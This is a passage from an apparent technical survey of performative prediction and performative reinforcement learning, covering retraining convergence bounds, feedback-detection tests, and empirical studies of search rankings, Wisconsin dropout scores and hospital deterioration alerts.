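The wrong formula removes about two thirds of the stable forecast's excess risk. The theorem guarantees only that the excess is at most 0.05, ten times the actual 0.005. The chosen forecast is still 0.19 away from the true optimum. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds that distance if either the true risk or the fitted risk is strongly convex. A designer can check strong convexity only for the fitted risk.

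The guarantee weakens quickly when people are unpredictable. If 5% of the population behaves arbitrarily and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Lin and Zrnic's bound allows an excess risk of 0.2 even with unlimited data, which is as large as the risk in the table. They acknowledge that their approach may not much help a designer who knows very little about the true response. In their simulations with moderately wrong formulas, the approach quickly reached a risk somewhat above the optimum and stayed there, while the derivative-free method improved slowly.

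The methods differ most in the number of deployments they need. The last column uses d = 10 and Δ = 0.1 and ignores constants, so its figures are only orders of magnitude.

| Method | What the designer must know or assume | Deployments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free search | performative risk is convex | d²/Δ² | 10,000 |
| Confidence bounds | a limit on the sensitivity | (1/Δ)^(d+1) | 100 billion |
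| Performative gradient descent | form of the data distribution; convex risk | at least d before the first full gradient | 10, plus the descent |
| Two-stage method | response shifts the data linearly | d/Δ | 100 |
| Fitted formula with k unknowns | a roughly correct formula | k/Δ², plus an error that never vanishes | 1,000 for k = 10 |

At 36 releases a year, 100 deployments would take almost three years. A platform could go faster by showing different models to different users at the same time, if users did not influence one another.

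### Changing people makes it harder to learn about them

Besides learning how people respond to a model, a designer may want to know whether a model trained on some people will work for others. People's responses make this harder to determine. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that influence their own training sample, the wider population, or both. One of its examples is a routing app tested in San Francisco before its release to the whole Bay Area.

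Suppose a sample of n people reacts to a model, the designer retrains on the altered sample, and at most m people change in each round. The bound on the model's excess risk in the original population includes two terms that vanish as the sample grows, plus one caused by the model's influence:

L_ℓ L_a 𝒟 × (gᵀ⁻¹ − 1)/(g − 1) × (m/n)^(1/p), where g = ε(1 + L_a)

L_ℓ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data, L_a is the most the fitted model can change per unit shift in the data, and 𝒟 is the greatest distance between two possible data points. T is the number of fits, and p, which is at least 1, is the order of the Wasserstein distance. The term is zero for the first fit because no earlier model has changed the data. After ten fits, the middle factor is about 2 if g is 0.5, but about 75 if g is 1.5. A larger sample removes the term only if the share of people who change falls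 towards zero. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

In the worst case, the sample and the population react in opposite ways. Drivers in San Francisco trust the app and make its forecasts come true, while drivers elsewhere distrust it and make its forecasts wrong. The app then looks accurate in the test but fails after release.

They advise deploying the first model, which was fitted to untouched data, and using the later, altered samples only to estimate what share of the population will react. Those samples misrepresent the original population but are still useful for learning how it responds.

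Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German labour market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had at least one changed feature 14 days later. A model that predicts long-term unemployment could cause such changes if job centres used it to assign people to training. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's loss in the population exceeds its training loss by at most about 0.3, of which 0.29 comes from the altered data. This guarantee is loose, since always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. They stress that the exercise is only an illustration, because historical records of predictions are usually unavailable. It therefore does not show that predictions caused any of the 1,816 changes.

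They also simulated job centres that sent between 1% and 50% of a second group of 41,585 people to training, and assumed that everyone trained found work. The bound rose with the share trained. The actual error need not rise with the bound, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but does not measure it.

### Detecting that a model has an effect

A designer may not know whether a model influences its data. Ordinary drift detectors can detect that data have changed but cannot identify the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that makes the predictions follow an arbitrary pattern and checks whether the data follow it too.

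1. The test divides the range of a feature into bands and gives every case in a band the same prediction, regardless of what a trained model would predict. After a fixed number of cases, the bands swap predictions, and the swapping continues throughout the test.
2. For each period between swaps, it measures whether cases of each class became more or less common where the predictions were right, and does the same where they were wrong.
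3. A statistical test compares the two sets of changes. A difference suggests that the predictions are affecting which cases arrive.

For example, spammers might send more messages of the kind that gets through the filter. A seasonal rise in spam would not usually follow the swaps, so it should affect both sets of changes alike.

The main experiments used simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which predictions made similar cases more common. The test detected this feedback more often when the periods between swaps were longer, because the feedback had more time to build up. It detected the feedback less often when a trained model handled more of the cases and the test handled fewer. In streams with no feedback, the test raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising, but they had set the significance level of each statistical test at 1%.

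To run this test, a bank would have to approve and reject applicants in an arbitrary pattern until the test ended. It would learn that its predictions have an effect, but not what effect a different model would have.

### The cost of finding out

To learn what a different model would do, the designer has to deploy models whose effects are unknown. In the coin example, spreading the trial models evenly between 0 and 0.5 raises the bank's average risk only slightly, to 0.2 from 0.1875 for the stable model. Applicants with X = −1 may be harmed more, because their repayment rate falls from 30% at 0 to 20% at 0.5. The search may end with a model that lowers the bank's risk, but that model need not benefit applicants, and it does not compensate those who defaulted during the trials.

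The bank could limit the harm by making only small changes, and a later section covers rules for how far each deployment may safely move from the last. But the effects of small changes are hard to distinguish from noise, and they show only how people respond to similar deployments. Suppose the service on the drivers' road tries forecasts of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The road fills each time, so a straight line fitted to these results predicts a full road whatever the forecast. The service would conclude that a forecast of 1 is exactly right, but announcing it would empty the road.

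Confidence bounds do not solve this problem, because the limit on sensitivity has to come from outside the data. The three trials are consistent with a sensitivity of zero, but the true sensitivity is infinite because the response jumps at a forecast of one half. The service could discover the jump only by announcing a forecast of one half or more and seeing how drivers respond.

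## How large are these effects in deployed systems?

Most experiments in this literature, including the credit and spam tests in earlier sections, simulate how people respond to the system. Measuring a real response requires estimating what people would have done if the system had shown them something else. Researchers have done this for search results, school dropout scores and hospital alerts, by randomising what people see or by comparing cases on either side of a cutoff.

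### Search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much a search engine can change what people click by rearranging its results. They built a Chrome extension that 85 volunteers used during everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement that could reorder or remove items, and then showed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Some searches kept the original arrangement as a control. The final data contained 45,625 clicks, after exclusions that included each volunteer's first four days.

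On an unaltered Google page, the top result got 43% of clicks. When it swapped places with the second result, it got 24%.

| Change to the Google results page | Share of its clicks that the top result lost |
|---|---|
| Swap with the second result | 44% |
| Swap with the third result | about 63% |
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add a shopping box and adverts | 44% |
| Swap with the second result and add a shopping box | 53% |
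| Swap with the second result and add a shopping box and adverts | 66% |

The last four rows are less certain, because they cover only the 3.2% of cases in which Google would have shown a shopping box.

Performative power, the largest average change a firm can cause, is hard to measure because nobody can try every action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the effect of any single action is a lower bound on performative power if users do not influence one another. Moving Google's top search result down two places cut its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over those clicks is at least 0.27.

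The same reasoning gives a much smaller number for search adverts. Hardt and colleagues apply it to an observational study by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing. The bound on performative power is therefore 0.0048. It is small because performative power averages over every showing, and most showings get no click. The same gain is 21% of the second slot's click rate, so whether the effect counts as large depends partly on whether it is measured per showing or relative to the existing click rate.

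In the browser experiment, whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that every ranking they tried was close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked results by clicks alone would therefore tend to keep whichever of these rankings it started with, which is the echo chamber that Miller and colleagues warned about. Clicks also reflected relevance, since Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there.

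The volunteers were a convenience sample, recruited in person or by email. Only about 600 of the searches were on Bing, where the effect looked larger but the estimate is very uncertain. The result for Google is better supported, because the European Commission reported a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places in its Google Shopping decision. The Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in that case, partly for demoting rival comparison sites.

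Mendler-Dünner and colleagues sketch how an investigator could use such measurements. Suppose a comparison site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If Google can divert about 53% of that traffic, it controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption, and the 53% scales down the 66% in the table by a guess about the second position.

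The extension drew a new arrangement for each search, so the volunteers were responding to single decisions. The analysis assumes that one altered page did not affect how they behaved on the next, so the changes had to be small. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had stopped after a week because users reacted to the worse results. The design leaves out slower responses to the ranking algorithm as a whole, such as users losing trust in it or site owners rewriting their pages to rank higher.

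This result does not yield a sensitivity either, because outsiders do not know how the gaps between scores are distributed. A search engine typically scores each result and sorts by score, so a change just larger than the gap between two scores swaps them. If the top two scores differed by 0.01 on every search, a change just over 0.01 would move at least 19% of clicks, a sensitivity of about 19 or more per unit of score. If the gaps varied widely, the same change would swap only a few pairs and the sensitivity would be far lower.

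### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. For each middle school pupil, it gave schools an estimated chance of graduating from high school on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils. The labels sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk.

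The state wanted to prevent dropout, so a high-risk label should be self-negating, bringing the pupil help that raises the chance of graduating. The system labelled a pupil high risk if the score plus a margin of about 0.03 fell below 0.785, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The evaluation tested the labels' effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just on either side of a boundary. These pupils are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the boundary measures the label's effect.

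Labeling a pupil high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labeling a pupil moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

In *Social Prediction*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt works, reports that the system "showed no effect", which overstates the evidence. The larger estimate roughly equals the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th, which would be a substantial gain. The comparison between moderate and high risk used 1,888 pupils close to the boundary. A study would need roughly four times as many to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points.

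Two earlier randomised trials of similar systems, which Perdomo and colleagues summarise, also found little effect. The US Department of Education ran one in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absenteeism, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. The other trial, in 41 schools over two years, reached similar conclusions. Because these trials assigned whole schools, they could detect general effects of having the system, such as teachers watching attendance more closely, which the Wisconsin comparison of labels misses because it measures only responses to single decisions. But the trials were too short to show whether the systems increase graduation.

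A label can change a pupil's prospects only through what the school does about it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. We therefore cannot tell from the Wisconsin data which schools ignored the labels and which gave help that didn't work. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that finding the pupils at risk was never the main difficulty. Five schools account for 10% of dropouts in the state, and a system that used only facts about schools and districts would have directed help just as well.

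The published figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. About 6% of pupils are at moderate risk, and their scores span a band 0.06 wide, so if scores are spread evenly there, each 0.01 of score contains 1% of pupils. Lowering every score by 0.01 would then move 1% of pupils from low to moderate risk and another 1% from moderate to high. At the estimated effects, this would raise the state's graduation rate by 0.07 percentage points, so the ratio of the rise in graduation to the fall in scores is 0.07. Even at the upper ends of both intervals, the ratio is only about 0.19.

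In the earlier linear retraining example, this corresponds to b = −0.07, far from the −1 at which retraining starts to cycle. Feedback through retraining would also be slow, because each new model learns from pupils who have reached graduation age, about five years after they got their labels.

The road example in earlier sections also had a cutoff, but every driver saw the same forecast, so the whole population jumped at once. In Wisconsin, a pupil's prospects may jump at the boundary, but the population as a whole changes smoothly because the scores are spread out. The ratio would be higher if a new model gave many more pupils scores near a boundary.

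### Hospital alerts

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and predicts whether the patient will soon get much worse. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied its use in four general units at Stanford Hospital. When a score reached 65, the system alerted the patient's nurse and physician, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist. No particular treatment was required.

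The researchers compared patients whose highest score fell just below 65 with those just above it, as in Wisconsin. Of 9,938 patients, 963 were within 7 points of the cutoff. The main outcome was an escalation in care, which meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the alert, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
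|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The alert thus appears to make its own prediction less likely to come true. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on patients from before the alerts began, whose scores no clinician saw, and found no significant jump at 65. But the main result is fragile, because the interval for escalations contained zero when they included patients more than 9 points from the cutoff. They also cite a review that found only one earlier trial that randomised individual patients to an early warning score. That trial found no significant change in transfers to intensive care.

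Escalation is hard to interpret as an outcome because staff decide whether to call the response team or move a patient. An alert could reduce escalations by keeping patients healthier or by changing when staff think an escalation is necessary. The effect on deaths would help separate these explanations, but its interval is too wide.

Gallo and colleagues also stress that they tested the model, the alert and the meeting together, so the study does not show how much of the effect came from the prediction. Staff responded to single alerts. A sensitivity would not mean much here, since the score is not a probability. An effect that is large for some patients can still be small for the population. About 0.7% of patients fall within each point of score near the cutoff, so if the hospital lowered the cutoff to 64, about 70 more patients in every 10,000 would trigger an alert. At the estimated effect,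 about 7 of them would avoid an escalation.

### Why falling accuracy is a poor measure

Hospitals could look for performative effects more cheaply by checking whether a model becomes less accurate after release. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. In one of its two hypothetical cases, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will soon collapse and doctors prevent the collapse, so the hospital's records show a false alarm. If the model correctly gave each of 100 such patients a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment cut the rate to 10%, doctors would have prevented about 30 collapses, but the model would seem to have greatly overestimated the risk.

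In the other case, a model gives a transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. Retraining on such deaths lowers the predicted chance for similar patients to 0%. The model is now accurate, although some of these patients might have lived with the machine.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out the general conditions under which a model can harm patients and still accurately separate high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. It also finds that a decline in this ability may mean the model is helping. A hospital that withdrew every model whose accuracy fell might therefore remove some of the most useful ones.

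Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model's influence. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant drop in accuracy for a model that predicts deaths after surgery. Clinicians acted on some of its predictions, but the drop can't be attributed to their actions because the original data covered both inpatients and outpatients, while the new test covered inpatients.

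Wisconsin's scores raise the same difficulty. They consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, as they would if prevention worked. For example, about 80% of white pupils with scores of about 0.35 graduated. This 45-percentage-point gap is much larger than the estimated effect of any label, so most of it probably has another cause.

### Pervasive, or too small to matter?

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works and concluded that performative effects occur whenever a model's predictions concern people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write more cautiously that predictions in the social world "generally" influence their target. The main estimates above all point in the expected direction, which fits the claim that effects are common. But even a tiny effect is enough to show that some effect exists, and for most purposes its size matters more.

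How large an effect must be to matter depends on what the model is for. A rise of 4.8 points in the chance of graduating would matter a great deal to a pupil and to a state deciding whether to fund the system, but an engineer who ignored it when retraining the model would lose little accuracy. In search, however, an engineer who trained a ranking model on raw clicks would make a large error by mistaking the effect of position for relevance.

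The number of steps between prediction and outcome may explain part of this contrast. A search result's position affects clicks within seconds. A dropout label has to reach a counsellor, who has to find help that works, and the pupil graduates or drops out years later. The hospital alert falls between the two. Three systems are too few to establish the pattern, and researchers did not choose them at random. For example, the search experiment studied an issue over which regulators had already imposed a large fine.

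Fybish and Susnjak propose that practitioners rate the strength of a performative effect separately from the harm it could do. This is sensible because a weak effect can still do serious harm. For example, a model that denies a handful of patients treatment that would have saved them hardly changes the overall distribution.

### From predictions to agents

In all these studies, a system showed something to a person, who then acted, so they provide little evidence of how strongly other drivers would respond to a self-driving car. The theory's traffic examples don't help because they are imagined. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives no traffic counts for its example of a jam on a recommended back road.

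The designs above would only partly transfer. Suppose a firm wants to know whether other drivers cut in more often because its cars always yield. It could randomise whether a car yields at each encounter, as the browser extension randomised each search. This would measure how drivers respond to a car yielding at that moment. But drivers who have learned from past encounters that these cars yield may cut in before seeing what the car does. Such drivers would be equally common in both groups, so the measured difference could be zero even if the fleet had changed how everyone drives.

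The firm would have to randomise the policy across whole cities to measure that response. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a similar approach for medical models, in which some hospital units or whole hospitals use the model and others do not. They warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

The number of cities would also limit what the firm could detect. Suppose the rate of cutting in varies between cities with a standard deviation of 3 per 100 encounters, and the firm tests its policy in 10 cities and keeps 10 as controls. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 1.3, so the firm could reliably detect only changes of about 4 per 100 or more. Recording more encounters in each city would not help, because the uncertainty comes from differences between cities. The firm could reduce that uncertainty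 by comparing each city with its own earlier rate, if it had measured that rate before its cars arrived.

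## What changes when the model is a policy that acts, and the world remembers?

A driver may pull out in front of a self-driving car because it slowed down, which is a response to an action, or because these cars are known to yield, which is a response to a policy. A Markov decision process can represent only the first, because its probabilities for the next state depend on the current state and action, not on how the car behaves in other situations.

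*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) removed this restriction. Deploying a policy π produces an environment with transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. Let V(φ, π) be the expected total reward of policy π in the environment that deploying φ produces, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. A policy π_S is performatively stable if it maximises V(π_S, π) over all π, meaning that no other policy does better in the environment π_S produces. A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, π), which scores each candidate in the environment it would itself produce.

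### Would a larger state solve the problem?

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, shows how randomising a self-driving car's behaviour in an experiment could mislead its designers, because the experiment misses how other drivers respond to the car's policy. In one example, careful driving on randomly chosen days reduces accidents and lengthens journeys only slightly, so the firm makes every car careful. Once other drivers know this, they take advantage of the cars, so journeys get longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The paper cites reports of drivers bullying timid self-driving cars.

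They compare this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone predicts your choice and fills a box with money, or leaves it empty, before you choose. In their version, translated to the road, the rewards are:

| | Driver expects the car to hold its place | Driver expects the car to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Car holds its place | 10 | 0 |
| Car yields | 15 | 5 |

Suppose drivers correctly expect the car to hold its place with probability p. Yielding earns 5 more than holding, whatever drivers expect. But the average reward is 5 + 5p, so a car that always yields earns 5 and one that never yields earns 10.

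One objection is that drivers' expectations are part of the world, so the designer should add them to the state. Holding its place would then be an ordinary action by which the car improves the next state. Suppose each encounter moves p a fraction k of the way towards what the car just did. Holding lowers the current reward by 5 and raises later rewards by a discounted total of 10kγ/(1 − γ(1 − k)), which exceeds 5 whenever kγ is more than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, an ordinary learning agent would therefore gain by holding its place if k is above about 0.11. If each encounter shifts expectations by only 0.1%, γ has to exceed 0.999 for holding to be worthwhile.

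The objection is therefore right when expectations build up through the agent's own encounters and the agent can track them, but often it can't. Drivers' beliefs are hidden, and many come from news reports or other cars of the same type. Someone who has read the car's source code knows its action probabilities before it has ever acted, so no record of past actions contains that belief. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor guesses the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably.

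A complete state may also be too large to write down. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no set of hypotheses that a computer can handle will include one that describes the world exactly. Performative reinforcement learning avoids this problem by leaving out the beliefs and recording only their effect, as a function of the policy.

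### A stable policy that earns less

The stable and optimal policies can differ even with only one state. In an example by Mandal and colleagues, an agent plays action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a earns ½ − εθ and action b earns ½ + εθ, with ε below ¼. Always playing b is stable, because at θ = 0 both actions earn ½ and the agent has no reason to change.

The average reward at θ is ½ + εθ − 2εθ², which peaks at ½ + ε/8 when θ = ¼. With ε = 0.2, the agent earns 0.525 a step instead of 0.5. But at θ = ¼ action a earns only 0.45 and action b earns 0.55, so playing a is worthwhile only because it raises the reward for b. An agent that retrained on these data would drop a because it earns less, and would lose the gain.

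### Retraining when the set of possibilities moves

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a predictive model converges if people react weakly enough to its predictions and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Their proof does not carry over directly to policies, because total reward is not generally a concave function of the policy. Mandal and colleagues therefore optimize over the policy's occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Total reward is then the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in d. Dividing d(s, a) by the total discounted visits to s recovers the policy.

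For any possible d, discounted visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. That flow depends on the transition probabilities, so when deployment changes them, the set of possible occupancy measures changes too.

Suppose a car starts out moving, and at each step it may get blocked for one step. The chance of getting blocked is 10% if it yields and 5% if it holds its place. With γ = 0.9, the total number of discounted visits is 10, and between 0.43 and 0.83 of them are to the blocked state, depending on the policy. Now suppose drivers learn that the car always yields, and the chances rise to 50% and 30%. Every policy now makes between 2.13 and 3.10 discounted visits to the blocked state. The two ranges don't overlap, so no policy can still achieve the visit counts that the car's designers calculated from the old data. In supervised learning, by contrast,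 the bank can choose from the same set of models in every round.

Mandal and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the problem so that each state has a weight that penalizes breaking its balance rule. The weights can take any values, so the set searched for the best ones never changes. They show that each round of retraining brings the weights closer to their stable values, and use this to derive a result about the policies.

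The proof also needs a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of d, which favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. Without the penalty, total reward is linear in d, and a tiny change in rewards can switch the best policy completely, as with the linear loss in an earlier section. Let ε_r and ε_p be the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transition probabilities to a change in d, and S the number of states. Retraining converges to the stable policy of the penalised problem if

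λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

### How far is the condition from practice?

With two states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to exceed about 40,700. The resulting policy would be stable, but the rewards would hardly affect it. If there are two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, they can shift the chosen occupancy measure by at most 0.00005, out of a total of 10 visits.

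Mandal and colleagues also bound how much less reward, before subtracting the penalty, the penalised policy earns than the best response to its environment. Ignoring constants, their bound for this example is about 85,000, although no policy can earn more than 10. The sensitivities would have to be about a ten-millionth for the bound to fall to 1. The theorem thus shows that convergence is possible but gives no usable threshold.

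Retraining did much better in the simulation. Several agents share control of one figure on a grid, where some cells carry heavy penalties. The first agent chooses a direction, and the others can override it but receive a small penalty for doing so. The first agent retrains and the others adapt to its policy, so they act as its changing environment. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining converged when the others responded smoothly, but not when they switched abruptly between options. With a fairly smooth response, it converged only if λ was large enough.

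Later work suggests that much of the 40,700 figure comes from the method of proof. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, study environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of known features. Their condition depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which may be very large. The two-state example with two actions is a special case with four features. If both sensitivities are 0.001, their theorem requires λ above about 0.04, while the earlier one requires about 4,100. However, the new theorem does not cover the original example, because here it limits the sensitivity of the transition probabilities to about 0.0018, however large the penalty.

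Both theorems so far assume the designer sees the whole new environment after each deployment. In practice the designer sees only what the deployed policy ran into. A car that always yields collects no data on what happens when it doesn't yield. For this case Mandal and colleagues add an overlap assumption, which requires the deployed policy to visit everything the best new policy would visit, at no less than a fixed fraction of the best new policy's rate. Retraining then converges if the designer collects enough data in each round.

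### When the world responds slowly

Drivers take time to learn how a new kind of car behaves. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) extended performative prediction to such gradual responses by letting the data depend on the history of deployed models. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) does the same for policies. In its framework, each round's environment depends on the current policy and the previous round's environment. If the designer keeps one policy in place and the past's influence is weak enough, the environment approaches a limit. A policy is stable if it is the best response to the limit environment it produces.

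Retraining can be steadier when the environment responds slowly. In the earlier example, where the outcome was 1 − 1.5θ, retraining diverged. If the outcome instead moves only halfway to its new value in each round, the retrained forecasts, starting from a forecast of 0, are 1, 0.25, 0.44 and 0.39, and they converge to the stable value of 0.4. If the forecaster waits for the outcome to settle before each retraining, the environment's memory has no effect and the forecasts diverge again.

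Memory slows convergence when the feedback would converge without it. Suppose a forecast θ moves the outcome toward 1 + 0.5θ. If the outcome gets there immediately, each retraining halves the distance to the stable forecast. If it moves 10% of the way per round, each retraining removes only 5% of that distance.

Rank and colleagues compare three retraining schedules. The first retrains every round. The second, which they adapted from Brown and colleagues, keeps each policy for several rounds, then retrains on the latest data. The third also keeps each policy for several rounds, but retrains on a weighted mix of the data from all those rounds. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a target distance of 0.1 from the stable policy, their bound for the first schedule is 20 rounds if the weight of the past is 0.5, and 108 if it is 0.9.

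Waiting reduces the number of retrainings and allows a smaller penalty if the environment depends only weakly on the current policy. Mixing the data reduces the number of samples needed per round, especially if the past matters a lot. With a past weight of 0.9 and ten rounds per policy, one permitted setting of the method needs a fifth of the samples that the second schedule needs. The mixed schedule also converged fastest in simulations. These results require a large enough penalty, so they don't contradict the forecaster example, where there was no penalty and waiting was harmful.

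### Searching for the optimal policy

All of these methods aim at a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first method proven to reach an optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required precision. As in the derivative-free methods described earlier, the designer deploys pairs of slightly altered policies and compares their rewards.

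The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. It also requires a penalty on overly predictable policies that is large enough to outweigh the environment's response. Under these conditions, there are no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

That last condition is again strict. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, no penalty satisfies it, because the term the penalty must outweigh grows with the penalty. Even under the most favorable assumptions about visits and smoothness, the sensitivity of the transition probabilities has to be below about 0.0002.

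The number of policies to evaluate grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the allowed shortfall from the optimum. For Δ = 0.1 this is 10,000, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Each policy can be evaluated only after the environment has responded to it, so at 36 releases a year the search would take almost 280 years. In a simulation, Chen and Huang's method earned more than repeated retraining, whether or not the penalty was counted.

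### What does an ordinary learning agent do?

Most reinforcement learning agents learn while they act, rather than being retrained in separate rounds. Bell and colleagues analyse agents that keep a running estimate of the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that any policy such an agent settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that policy. Ratifiability amounts to performative stability.

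In the table of driving rewards, the only ratifiable policy is always to yield, so an agent that settles on a policy ends up earning 5 instead of 10. Some problems have several ratifiable policies. If two copies of an agent earn 2 when both choose a, 1 when both choose b, and nothing otherwise, then always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable.

An agent may also never settle. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities, Damascus or Aleppo, you will be in and goes there. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one, since Death is then wrong half the time. Many agents choose the action with the highest estimated value almost every time and explore occasionally, so they never toss a fair coin. While such an agent favours Damascus, Aleppo is safer, so its estimates change and it switches. Damascus then becomes safer, and it switches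 back. The same cycle occurs in the drivers' road example from earlier sections, but here a stable policy exists, though the agent cannot express it.

Other agents choose at random, with higher probabilities for the actions they value more. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which these agents' policies don't converge either. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often, but whenever the agent gets close to it, the rewards push it away. The frequencies of its actions can converge even though its policy does not. Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but an abrupt response can rule one out.

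An agent can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by choosing whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal and colleagues built such an agent using infra-Bayesianism, a framework for uncertainty to which an agent can't assign probabilities. Their agent keeps a set of possible worlds, calculates the least each policy would earn in any of them, and picks the policy with the highest minimum.

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and the open box always contains 1. With predictor accuracy q, taking only the closed box earns 10q on average and taking both earns 11 − 10q, so taking one box is better when q exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold, but it had been given the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test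 therefore supports the agent's decision method, but provides no evidence that the agent could learn how people respond to it.

Preparing for the worst also hurts performance when the world is safe. In a separate test, the better of two options sometimes carried a hidden risk of a very large loss. In worlds that were almost always safe, the cautious agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an agent that correctly believed they were safe. In worlds that were almost always risky, its median shortfall was 9.6, compared with about 610 for an agent that wrongly believed they were safe.

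### Mixing policies does not remove the problem

Farina and Perdomo showed that someone deploying predictive models can always reach a form of stability by drawing a model at random from a mixture, however abruptly people respond. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves that this guarantee fails for policies that act over several steps.

A car that has to cross two junctions in a row illustrates a special case of his counterexample. At each junction it can choose manoeuvre 1 or 2. Only one of them is safe, and it is the same one at both junctions. The other drivers' habits determine which one is safe, and those drivers settle into whichever habits the car's policy handles worse. The unsafe manoeuvre ends the journey, while crossing both junctions gives a total reward of 8.1.

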